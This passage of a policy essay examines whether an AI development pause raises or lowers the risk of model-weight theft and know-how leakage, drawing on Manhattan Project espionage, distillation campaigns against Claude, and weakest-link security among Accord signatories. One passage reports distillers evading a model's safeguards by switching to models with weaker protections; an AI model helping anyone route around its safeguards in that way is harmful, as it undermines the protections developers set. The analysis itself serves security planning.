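Coercion is harder to document, because a state that threatens an employee or the employee's family has strong reason to keep it secret. Aschenbrenner writes that states threaten and seduce employees effectively and on a large scale, but he doesn't describe a case at an AI developer. A long pause would give a state more time to find someone vulnerable. If the developer also cut the number of people with access, the state would have fewer targets, but each would be more valuable.

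Loyalty to another state played a large part in the theft of atomic bomb secrets from the Los Alamos laboratory in the 1940s. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and committed communist, offered to help Soviet intelligence in 1941 and later worked at Los Alamos. In The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, an extract from his 1950 confession, he says he first meant only to tell the Soviet Union that work on a bomb was under way. Soviet officials asked for more, and he eventually gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb's design.

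Most of the Los Alamos spies volunteered. American security officers caught several Soviet attempts to recruit scientists in Berkeley and Chicago but missed Fuchs and others who had offered their services, according to OSTI. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit this person but never identified them. An AI developer that looked only for staff in contact with foreign agents could miss someone like this until after the theft.

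Spies inside the Manhattan Project probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The project was one of the fastest research programmes in history, so a developer can't expect to avoid disloyal employees simply by continuing to race.

### Opposition to a monopoly

Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, was 19 when he contacted a Soviet agent in 1944. In statements he released in 1997, he wrote that he had feared an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. The Los Angeles Times article *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944* quotes him as expecting "a very limited contact". According to a book on the case, he then gave the Soviet Union its first description of implosion, the method that set off the plutonium bomb.

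Hall did not admit to any specific act of spying, and he was explaining his motives more than 50 years later, so his account may flatter him. But an employee at a paused AI company could reason much as he did. A company that stops developing its best model and keeps it from everyone else still has a monopoly on it, and the employee might not trust the company or its government with that power. A pause under an international agreement that gave other countries access to the same models would give employees less reason to leak.

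Such leaks can stay hidden for decades. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he never faced charges, according to the Nuclear Museum. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) reports that historians did not confirm another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019.

### Anger at a halt

No known theft of an AI model resulted from anger at a pause. Some staff would surely oppose one, but it is hard to say how many. Even at Anthropic, fewer than one in ten employees had signed the July statement on pacing by the first evening, and those who hadn't may have had many reasons.

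Employees angry about a pause would act differently depending on why they opposed it. The investor Paul Graham thinks slowing down could give China an advantage, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). An employee who agreed would defeat their own purpose by sending the weights to China, and would be more likely to join another American company. Someone who thought everyone should have the model might post it online, where China could download it.

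The Meta and Mistral leaks described earlier are better evidence of the danger of sharing copies of a model with outsiders than of what angry employees would do. Neither company had paused. The leaks matter for a pause because a developer may want outside researchers to study its model, and it should avoid giving them copies.

### Coxon's resignation

People who strongly disagree with their employer can also say so openly. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which Coxon accuses both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself.

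Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that pressure to race forces companies to cut corners. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). There is no sign that he leaked weights or code.

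The first post of his protest drew more than 115 million views within a day or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, but said he thought Anthropic was trying its best. At OpenAI, a safety employee publicly backed a slowdown, and Sam Altman told staff that the company was open to one. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after the resignation. Coxon's influence on these responses is uncertain, because the Hugging Face break-in had already raised many of the same concerns.

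Coxon objected to racing, so a pause would have partly satisfied him, and his resignation is little evidence of what someone who objected to a pause would do. But he made a serious protest without leaking anything, and a developer could make it easier for opponents of a pause to do the same by letting them criticise the decision publicly and keep their shares if they leave. Neither measure would stop a spy, but each might make a leak less likely from an employee who mainly wants others to hear the objection.

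### How a pause could make theft harder

While a developer is improving its models, many researchers and machines use the weights. Training programs regularly save copies to recover from failures, and teams load different versions for their experiments. During a pause, the developer can shut down much of this activity, delete the spare copies and move engineers from research to security.

Limiting how many people can copy a model's weights could lower the risk of a leak by more than resentment of a pause would raise it. Suppose that each person with access has a one in 2,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year. If 2,000 people have access, the chance of at least one leak in a six-month pause is about 39 per cent. With 200 people it is about 5 per cent. Even if the pause made each of those 200 people twice as likely to leak, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

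The calculation assumes that the people who keep their access are no more dangerous than the rest. A planted spy would try hard to be among them. Fuchs would probably have kept his access after such a cut at Los Alamos, because he played a major part in developing the implosion bomb. Carr and McGehee judge that his information was almost certainly the most useful to the Soviet Union because he knew so much. People who lose access to the weights also still have the know-how they remember.

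### Taking the weights offline

A paused developer can go further and take a model offline by copying the weights to encrypted drives, locking the drives in a guarded vault and deleting every copy on its servers. Hackers then can't reach the weights over a network, however many software flaws they know about. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

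The developer still faces the risk of physical theft and of betrayal by people who can decrypt the drives. A two-terabyte model fits on one portable drive, which is easy to lock away but also easy to steal. Splitting the decryption key among five people, so that any three can unlock the model together, reduces the risk. If each has a 1 per cent chance of betraying the developer, and they decide independently, the chance that at least three do so is about one in 100,000. The chance would be much higher if one state could threaten several of them at once.

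Taking a model offline doesn't protect it if a spy has already copied it or if the developer overlooks a backup. It also doesn't protect know-how. When the pause ends, the developer must load the model onto its servers again, so it needs better defences ready by then.

The main drawback of locking a model away, as with a waiting period, is that safety researchers can't study it. A developer that has paused to improve its security, or to give governments time to negotiate, may be able to accept this. A developer that needs the research to continue could keep one copy running at an isolated site for a small group of researchers, but it would then have to guard that copy against both hackers and the researchers themselves.

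### The lack of direct evidence

No published study appears to have measured whether pauses raise or lower the rate of theft. No leading AI developer has stopped all frontier development for months, so researchers have no full pause to study.

The partial pauses of 2026 were too short to provide much evidence on whether a pause attracts theft. No theft has come to light from OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in August, but that would be likely whether or not the halt raised the risk. If the monthly risk were 3 per cent, the chance of two weeks without a theft would be more than 98 per cent. If the halt had tripled that risk, the chance would still have been about 95 per cent. A theft might also have gone unnoticed.

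Developers could collect better evidence by comparing attempted break-ins and unusual access to weights before, during and after a pause. Attempts are more common than successful thefts, so a change would show up sooner. The records would still miss the most skilful attackers, and detected attempts could rise just because the extra security staff had become better at spotting them.

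## Whether know-how can be held back during a slowdown

A leading developer can secure its model weights for six months, but its researchers will still remember how they built the model. They talk to friends at other companies, publish papers and change jobs, and rivals may discover the same methods independently. The developer can lose much of its lead in these ways even without a theft.

### How methods spread

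Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to get hold of a developer's techniques. Most also threaten weights, but six are specific to know-how, such as drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The experts they consulted thought even amateurs could exploit former employees.

Gossip between companies is common. In the Redwood Research essay *How useful is the information you get*, Buck describes hearing "great gossip" about one AI company from friends at another, and hearing things from researchers that sound like leaks of important secrets. Some companies are good at tracking such rumours about their competitors.

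Developers have also given away major advances by publishing them. Google described the transformer in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their models on it. A developer that stops publishing still reveals information whenever it releases a model, because outsiders can infer part of the model's design from its answers, speed and test scores. Some ideas, such as training a model to reason before it answers, are obvious to anyone who uses the product.

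Even perfect secrecy can't stop a rival from making the same discovery. In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which show how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. They had probably found the same pattern in their own experiments, though they could also have heard about it through gossip. Trade secret law generally allows independent discovery, and AI may make it easier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* quotes someone wondering how soon AI will work out the recipe for Coca-Cola from the ingredients on the can.

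### Staff who change jobs

AI researchers change employers often. In a 2025 report on technology hiring, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its staff for at least two years, Google DeepMind 78 per cent, OpenAI 67 per cent and Meta 64 per cent. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

At those rates, if 200 people at one company knew an unpublished technique, about 11 of them would leave within six months if the company were Anthropic, or about 19 if it were OpenAI. Some would go to universities or start their own companies, and many would keep the secret. But if each of the 19 had a one in ten chance of passing the technique to a rival, the chance that at least one did so would be 86 per cent.

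California law does little to slow employees' moves between AI developers, and most leading American developers are based there. It voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor. Employers can still require staff to keep secrets and sue those who don't, but California courts won't block a move just because the new job would make it hard for someone not to use what they know.

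Lawsuits work best when the employee has taken files, because an employee who only remembers a two-line improvement leaves no such evidence. *Can You Actually Keep It Secret?*, an article by the law firm SLW, describes how engineers who left Motorola for its competitor Hytera took thousands of documents and the source code for Motorola's digital radios. An appeals court upheld the judgment against Hytera in 2024.

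British employers can do more than Californian ones to delay a departing employee's move to a rival. They can put departing staff on *garden leave*, a paid notice period in which the employee does no work and can't start elsewhere. They can also enforce reasonable non-compete clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used such clauses to keep some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. A Californian company can offer staff similar pay to stay, but it generally can't stop them from resigning and joining a rival the next day.

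### Distillation

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it has found Chinese companies using resellers and fake accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

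The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave these figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
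| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges by DeepSeek in those two weeks in July as it had reported in February, though it may also have become better at detecting them. It also accused MiniMax and SenseTime of collecting Claude's answers through resellers, but gave no totals. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had earlier accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June in a letter to US lawmakers. That count partly overlaps with the figure in the table.

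These totals don't show how much ability the companies copied. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot sent some of its customers' questions to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and kept at least some of the answers for training. Anthropic also has a stake in the subject, because it wants tighter chip controls and argues that distillation makes the existing ones look less effective than they are. But it can see the traffic, and the US government broadly agrees with the company.

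In their September 2026 warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development. Their evidence on DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is weaker. Several of the models they list as sources for R1 and V3, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Brundage, writing soon after R1's release, had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek distilled R1 from OpenAI's o1, and noted that R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models.

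Chinese models were three to nine months behind by most recent estimates, even with distillation. They would presumably be further behind without it, so a leader that stopped others from distilling its models might lengthen its lead.

A developer that pauses gives distillers nothing new to copy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a developer keeps selling an old model during a pause, rivals can copy that model more thoroughly, but they can't use it to copy a better model that the developer has kept private. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not made available to the general public.

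Better safeguards can also push distillers towards other developers. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. When the model's safeguards got in the way, Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their protections were weaker.

### How long a secret lasts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a technique gives its owner an advantage. The advantage ends when a better method replaces the technique or when others discover it. They think some techniques stay valuable for only weeks, while others might last for years.

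OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is the case with the clearest dates. Work on the method was under way by November 2023, and OpenAI kept it secret for ten months. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 came out, so hiding the model's existence seems to have protected the method for longer than withholding the details after release did. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, in which case o1's release mattered less. Even so, a paused developer that has made an important discovery would be wise not to release a model that reveals it.

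Most secrets probably don't last as long. Buck estimates that access to one company's private information is worth about as much as knowing what outsiders will know 2.5 months later. Company employees Buck asked gave similar estimates. But Buck is a well-connected outsider and was judging how useful the information would be for making AI safe. A rival that wants to build a better model may value different secrets and have worse sources.

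If 2.5 months is roughly right for technical secrets too, rivals will learn much of what the leader knows long before a six-month pause ends. A year off work would be long enough for most of a departing researcher's secrets to become outdated, but six months would have been too short for OpenAI's reasoning method.

Losing a secret does less damage if the leader's advantage comes mainly from compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that differences in training compute explain 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance among frontier models. Technical methods matter more below the frontier, where they let developers build smaller, cheaper models with the same ability. The study leaves out reasoning models and uses only a few benchmarks, so it may miss some of the most valuable recent secrets.

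Some techniques also work better with more compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites research that found this was true of much past progress in algorithms. A rival with few chips would gain less from learning such a technique than the leader does. The paper adds that a frontier company might slow others' progress by keeping some innovations to itself. But in its model, developers with small budgets still catch up in the long run, as long as the field continues to share some progress.

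### Skills that people can't write down

A rival that learns a method still has to make it work. Machine learning papers often describe a simple idea whose results are hard to reproduce because they depend on many small adjustments that only a few people know how to make.

In a 1995 study of nuclear weapons design, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designers depend on *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words or diagrams. They drew on interviews with designers and the histories of national bomb programmes.

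Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design principle of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet programme still took four years from its full-scale start in August 1945 to its first test. Britain took nearly six years, from January 1947 to October 1952, though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Manhattan Project had taken about three. Tacit knowledge can explain only part of these delays, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

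MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that countries could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if design work stopped and no new generation learned the skills. Anyone who wanted such weapons later would have to reinvent some of the work, even with the old documents. They thought a ban on testing might also cause some loss of skill.

Their study suggests that stolen documents are worth less than they seem, and that a rival gains more by hiring the people who did the work. It also suggests that a long pause would erode the leader's own skills. A six-month pause is probably too short to erode them much, since the staff would still be there and could practise on older models. The two sociologists had in mind something closer to a halt lasting decades.

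AI developers may lose less skill during a pause than weapons designers would. Engineers can store a working training system as code and run it again, and they can test ideas far more cheaply than bomb designers could. AI models can also supply some practical skill. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments for its models and for research on model design. A rival may therefore be able to use a model for some of the work it once had to hire people to do.

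### What a slowdown changes

A leader that slows down produces fewer new ideas for others to learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of slowdowns, includes this effect by having the rival progress through both its own work and ideas that spread from the leader.

Suppose a rival nine months behind gets 30 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and each idea takes four months to reach it. If the leader stops completely, the rival continues at its old pace for four months and then slows to 70 per cent of that pace. It catches up after about 11 months instead of nine. A six-month pause, however, sets the rival back only about two and a half weeks, because the leader's earlier ideas keep reaching it for the first four months.

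Departures could cancel out this benefit. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models may join a faster developer, which would gain their skills as well as anything they reveal. If a pause doubled OpenAI's rate of departures, about 36 of the 200 people in the earlier example would leave in six months, instead of 19. On the same assumptions, the chance that a simple secret leaked would rise only from 86 to 98 per cent. The extra departures would matter more for a complicated training system, since a rival might need to hire several members of the same team to reproduce it.

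The developer could try to keep these people by paying them more or giving them interesting safety work. But safety research can also produce methods that make models more capable. One example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to specify. It later helped turn language models into useful assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a rival that had learned the method early could have improved every later model it trained.

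A leader that uses a pause to work on safety therefore has to decide what to share. Publishing everything may help rivals build more capable models, but if it publishes nothing, rivals may overtake it with models that are less safe than they could have been. Buck thinks methods for aligning current models are the most important subject on which company staff know much more than outsiders, so withholding new methods could do real harm.

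Know-how may also become more important if the slowdown limits training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most progress at the frontier to larger training runs. If only compute were limited, developers would have to rely more on better methods, so they would have more reason to look for new ones and their rivals would want them more.

### Compartments inside the company

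Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments the main way to protect techniques. The developer divides its work so that each person knows only what their job requires and few people know a complete method. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who know a technique from 200 to 20 would lower the chance of a leak through departures from 86 to about 18 per cent.

At the third of five security levels, a developer formally classifies its information and separates its networks. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, thorough background checks, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Developers might need government help and years of preparation to reach those two levels.

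The lost productivity that worries Thiergart matters less for capabilities work during a deliberate slowdown, but strict compartmentalization of information could also hold back safety research. Ajeya Cotra describes a small example in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI. While METR was preparing its report on AI risks, only a few of its staff could discuss all the information that companies had supplied. When a wider group of colleagues could discuss it, they raised many points that the small group had not considered. In a related exercise, one employee had to hide what he was learning from his manager for three weeks.

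A paused developer could strictly limit which staff know its methods for training more capable models, while leaving safety teams free to talk. It would still have to decide whether to restrict research that serves both capability and safety, as work on training models with human feedback did. These limits also would not stop others from discovering the same methods independently.

### Restricting research everywhere

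A ban on certain research in every major country would also make independent discovery less likely. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plans, one participant argued for legal penalties for researchers who share technical advances with each other. The participant feared that someone would otherwise publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, where limits on large data centres wouldn't help. The United States has long restricted what experts may publish about nuclear weapons and military radar.

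Other participants objected that limits on technical discussion would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it in secret, so the agreement between them might not last. The participant who proposed the penalties conceded that foreign countries would have a reason to invest more in their own research if the United States kept such knowledge from them.

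A ban would need an international agreement because it would have to cover far more people than one company's compartments do, and a country that ignored it could gain a large advantage. A single developer can start dividing its own work into compartments immediately.

### Publishing everything except the weights

Under Plan A's publication rule, leaks of know-how would stop mattering because everyone would already have it. Companies would no longer need to compartmentalize information or put departing staff on garden leave to protect their methods. Cotra notes that publication would also make it much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into its models.

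A leading developer that publishes its methods gives up the part of its lead that comes from them. If it published everything while pausing alone, it would help its rivals overtake it. It would lose less if most of its advantage came from compute, although rivals with plenty of chips could still catch up faster. Plan A tries to avoid an unequal race by controlling the chips on both sides.

Those controls work best for methods that need a lot of compute. The AI Futures Project notes that some advances spread easily, such as a new model design, while others are hard to pass on, such as a huge collection of training tasks or software built around particular chips. It wants regulators to steer companies towards advances that are hard to pass on. If someone published a much more efficient method, people outside the monitored data centres could use it too, and governments could not take it back.

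## Security when several developers slow down together

American AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart in capability, so a long slowdown needs several of them to take part. Their models will be about equally good, so if a thief steals the least secure developer's weights, the whole group loses its lead over the thief, however well the others guard theirs.

A joint slowdown can also create more attractive targets for theft. If the members agree on a ceiling for capability, those that are slightly behind will reach it too. Several companies will then hold a model worth stealing, where before there may have been only one or two.

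### The weakest link in numbers

Suppose six developers have similar models, and each has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen during a slowdown. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 per cent. The table shows how much that chance changes if one developer is careless.

| Risk at each of five developers | Risk at the sixth | Chance of at least one theft |
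|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 26% |
| 5% | 30% | 46% |
| 1% | 30% | 33% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% |

The five careful developers can lower the group's total risk from 46 to 33 per cent by each cutting their own risk to 1 per cent, which would take advanced defences at all five companies. The total would fall further, back to 26 per cent, if the careless developer instead cut its risk to 5 per cent, a level the others have already reached.

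Real risks are not independent, because the developers share software and suppliers, and one flaw could expose several of them at once. Thefts would then tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one theft would be lower than in the table, but a thief could take several models. However the risks are linked, the chance in the second row must be between 30 per cent (the careless developer's own risk) and 55 per cent (the sum of all six risks). Thieves also choose their targets, so if five companies improve their defences, more thieves may try the sixth and push its risk above 30 per cent.

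A company that improves its security alone therefore does little to reduce the group's risk of theft. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to improve its security, and Amodei may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If Anthropic were one of the six careful developers in the first row and cut its risk from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall only from 26 to 23 per cent.

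Leaving the careless developer out of the group doesn't solve the problem either. That developer would still have a model worth stealing, and it could keep advancing while the others slowed down.

### Why members spend too little

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer called problems of this kind *weakest-link public goods*. His example was a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so nobody gains from building higher than the lowest wall.

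Hal Varian, another economist, applied the idea to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). In his model, the system holds with probability *P*(*x*), where *x* is the lowest effort that any member makes. Member *i* gains *v<sub>i</sub>* if the system holds and bears a cost of *c<sub>i</sub>* for each unit of effort. The member stops adding effort when *P*′(*x*), the extra chance of success from another unit, falls to *c<sub>i</sub>*/*v<sub>i</sub>*. The member with the highest ratio of cost to benefit stops first, and then the others have no reason to continue. The group as a whole would do best to continue until *P*′(*x*) fell to the sum of the members' unit costs divided by the sum of their benefits, which is lower than the first member's ratio unless all the members have the same ratio.

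Similar members may therefore spend about the right amount on security, as long as each trusts the others to do the same. But when members differ, a developer with a small security team and little to lose from a theft can determine how well companies with far more at stake are protected.

AI developers fit this theory only roughly, because a careful developer's spending on security still helps somewhat when another developer is careless. In the second row of the table, taking one percentage point off a careful developer's risk lowers the group's risk by 0.57 points, while taking one point off the careless developer's risk lowers it by 0.77 points. The second reduction probably also costs less, since the careless developer hasn't yet made the easy improvements.

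The careful members may gain by paying for the careless one's security. Suppose a theft from any of the six would cost each of them $1 billion, and that cutting the careless developer's chance of a theft to 5 per cent would cost $400 million. This would lower the chance of a theft from the group by about 19 percentage points, which is worth roughly $190 million to each company. The careless developer wouldn't spend $400 million to gain $190 million, but the other five could pay $80 million each and still be about $110 million better off. A theft would also harm the public, so a government has reason to pay part of the cost.

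### What the White House Accord requires

Six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) joined a group of this kind on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

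The Accord does not slow anyone down, although executives had suggested slowing frontier development before the summit where they signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The text asks each company for four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

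1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

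None of the four layers requires a company to protect its weights from theft. The first covers models that break into other people's systems but does not mention intruders in the developer's own. Some controls would help against both, since a monitor that detects a model sending out unusual amounts of data might also detect an intruder doing so.

In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists. (The December list has SpaceX in place of xAI.)

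| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an outside auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place; aimed to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The auditors have no deadline, and all the commitments are voluntary. The January standards are also internal, so a careless company could set itself an easy standard.

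The Accord could still lead to a common security standard. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and that the text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. His office oversees the US intelligence agencies, so the task force would be a natural place to discuss model theft.

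Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, although their data centres run models for other developers. A copy of a member's weights stored at a company outside the group is as useful to a thief as a copy stored at the member's own site.

### How the companies' promises compare

All six companies have published safety frameworks, which appear among the 12 in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their promises about theft differ widely:

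| Company and date of framework | Protection for weights |
|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | SL2 with extra measures for models that could help with severe misuse; SL3 once AI has substantially sped up AI progress; SL4 for a model that can replace any of its AI research teams |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its existing protections or better; roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
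| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards that its leaders judge sufficient |
| Meta, 2025 | For its highest risk class, protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, 2025 | Enough to stop a motivated thief who has no state behind them |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Access to the weights of frontier models only for essential staff at first, with rigorous security |

Even Google and Anthropic, which both use RAND's scale, would protect similar models differently. Anthropic recommends SL4 once AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, while Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends only SL3 for a substantial acceleration. Google reasons that the speedup comes from models combined with the company's own ways of working, so the weights alone are worth less to a thief. Google also adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its specific measures, so two companies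 could both claim SL3 with quite different defences.

Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" and wrote that one developer's measures lose much of their social value if others don't apply them too. Google's 2026 framework describes its recommended security levels as "of limited social utility" unless the entire field adopts them.

The calculation above partly supports this. When one developer stays at 30 per cent, advanced defences at the other five still lower the group's risk by 13 points, which is a poor return on five expensive programmes but far from worthless. Google's argument is also weaker for a company that is ahead. A thief who can't steal the leader's model has to take an older or weaker one, so the leader's security has value even if nobody else improves.

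Under the framework, this argument allows Google to accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If all six companies adopted this rule, each could justify weak security by citing another's. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors, as several companies do, could let standards slip across the industry. By contrast, Anthropic has promised in its policy to match competitors' more effective measures if it can do so at a similar cost, according to GovAI.

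Google says its actual security may often exceed its recommendations, but other companies would find this hard to confirm. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, welcomes the measures against insiders that Google added to SL2, such as background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams. It also notes that Google doesn't explain when it would involve outside experts or what information they would receive.

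### The risk from auditors and evaluators

A group that sets a common standard needs outsiders to check that its members meet it, but anyone given access to a model could steal it or be targeted by thieves. This risk applies to the Accord's auditors and would apply to the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Governments want access too. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with a Commerce Department testing centre before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. If the testers run a model on government computers, there is another copy for thieves to target.

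The public knows little about how the US government protects its priority access to frontier AI systems. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks President Trump to publish the framework for reviewing these systems, which grants this access through a confidential process.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to have deep access, which can include a model's internals, its training process and interviews with staff. To limit the security risk, only part of the audit team would see the most sensitive material, at the company's own offices and under strict confidentiality agreements. If information is too sensitive to share at all, an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary. The paper also proposes a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry, to slow the spread of know-how.

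On a rough estimate, the extra people seem worth having. Suppose each of the six careful developers lets 20 evaluators copy its weights during a six-month slowdown, and each evaluator has a one in 2,000 chance of leaking them in a year, as in the earlier example about employees. The chance of at least one theft would rise from 26 to about 29 per cent, or by much less if the evaluators could use the models without copying them. By comparison, finding a careless developer and getting it to improve would lower the chance from 46 to 26 per cent.

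An auditing firm that works for all six companies would be a more serious danger, because its files would describe the weaknesses of each one. A single break-in at the firm could help a thief steal from all six. The firm should store those files at the companies, and its own security should be at least as good as theirs.

Audits can also miss a careless member. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. Audits at levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Level 1, the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues propose as the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The audits they propose would cover model theft, whereas the Accord asks auditors to check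 only the controls it lists.

### Open releases and competition law

A member of the group can legally undo the others' security by publishing its model's weights. Publication is equivalent to a 100 per cent chance of theft, and if the members' models are similar, it would give everyone roughly what the others were guarding. Google's framework allows the company to publish a dangerous model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, and Nvidia regularly publishes the weights of its models.

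Publishing old weights is riskier during a slowdown, because a year-old model may still be as capable as any the group has. Members would need to agree not to publish the weights of any model above a set capability level, whatever its age.

The developers would also need legal protection, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A joint decision to hold back better products could look like an illegal limit on output. Cooperation on security is easier to defend. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce these laws, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

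A security standard could still cause legal trouble if the largest companies used it to keep out smaller rivals. The Accord doesn't remove these risks, because it creates no new law. Congress could remove them by setting the standard itself or by exempting narrowly defined cooperation.

### When the group includes China

An agreement between the United States and China would add more companies that could be targeted, but it might also stop the most capable thief from stealing. If four Chinese developers joined the six careful American ones and each of the ten had a 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one theft would be 40 per cent. If the agreement also stopped the two governments from stealing and halved every developer's risk, the chance would fall to 22 per cent, slightly less than for the six American companies alone.

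In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but says that members of the regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. Relaxing defences in this way could make security much less expensive, but it would be risky between rival states. If the agreement collapsed, a developer that had relaxed its defences against China might need years to rebuild them. Each side would also have reason to steal the other's best model in case of a collapse.

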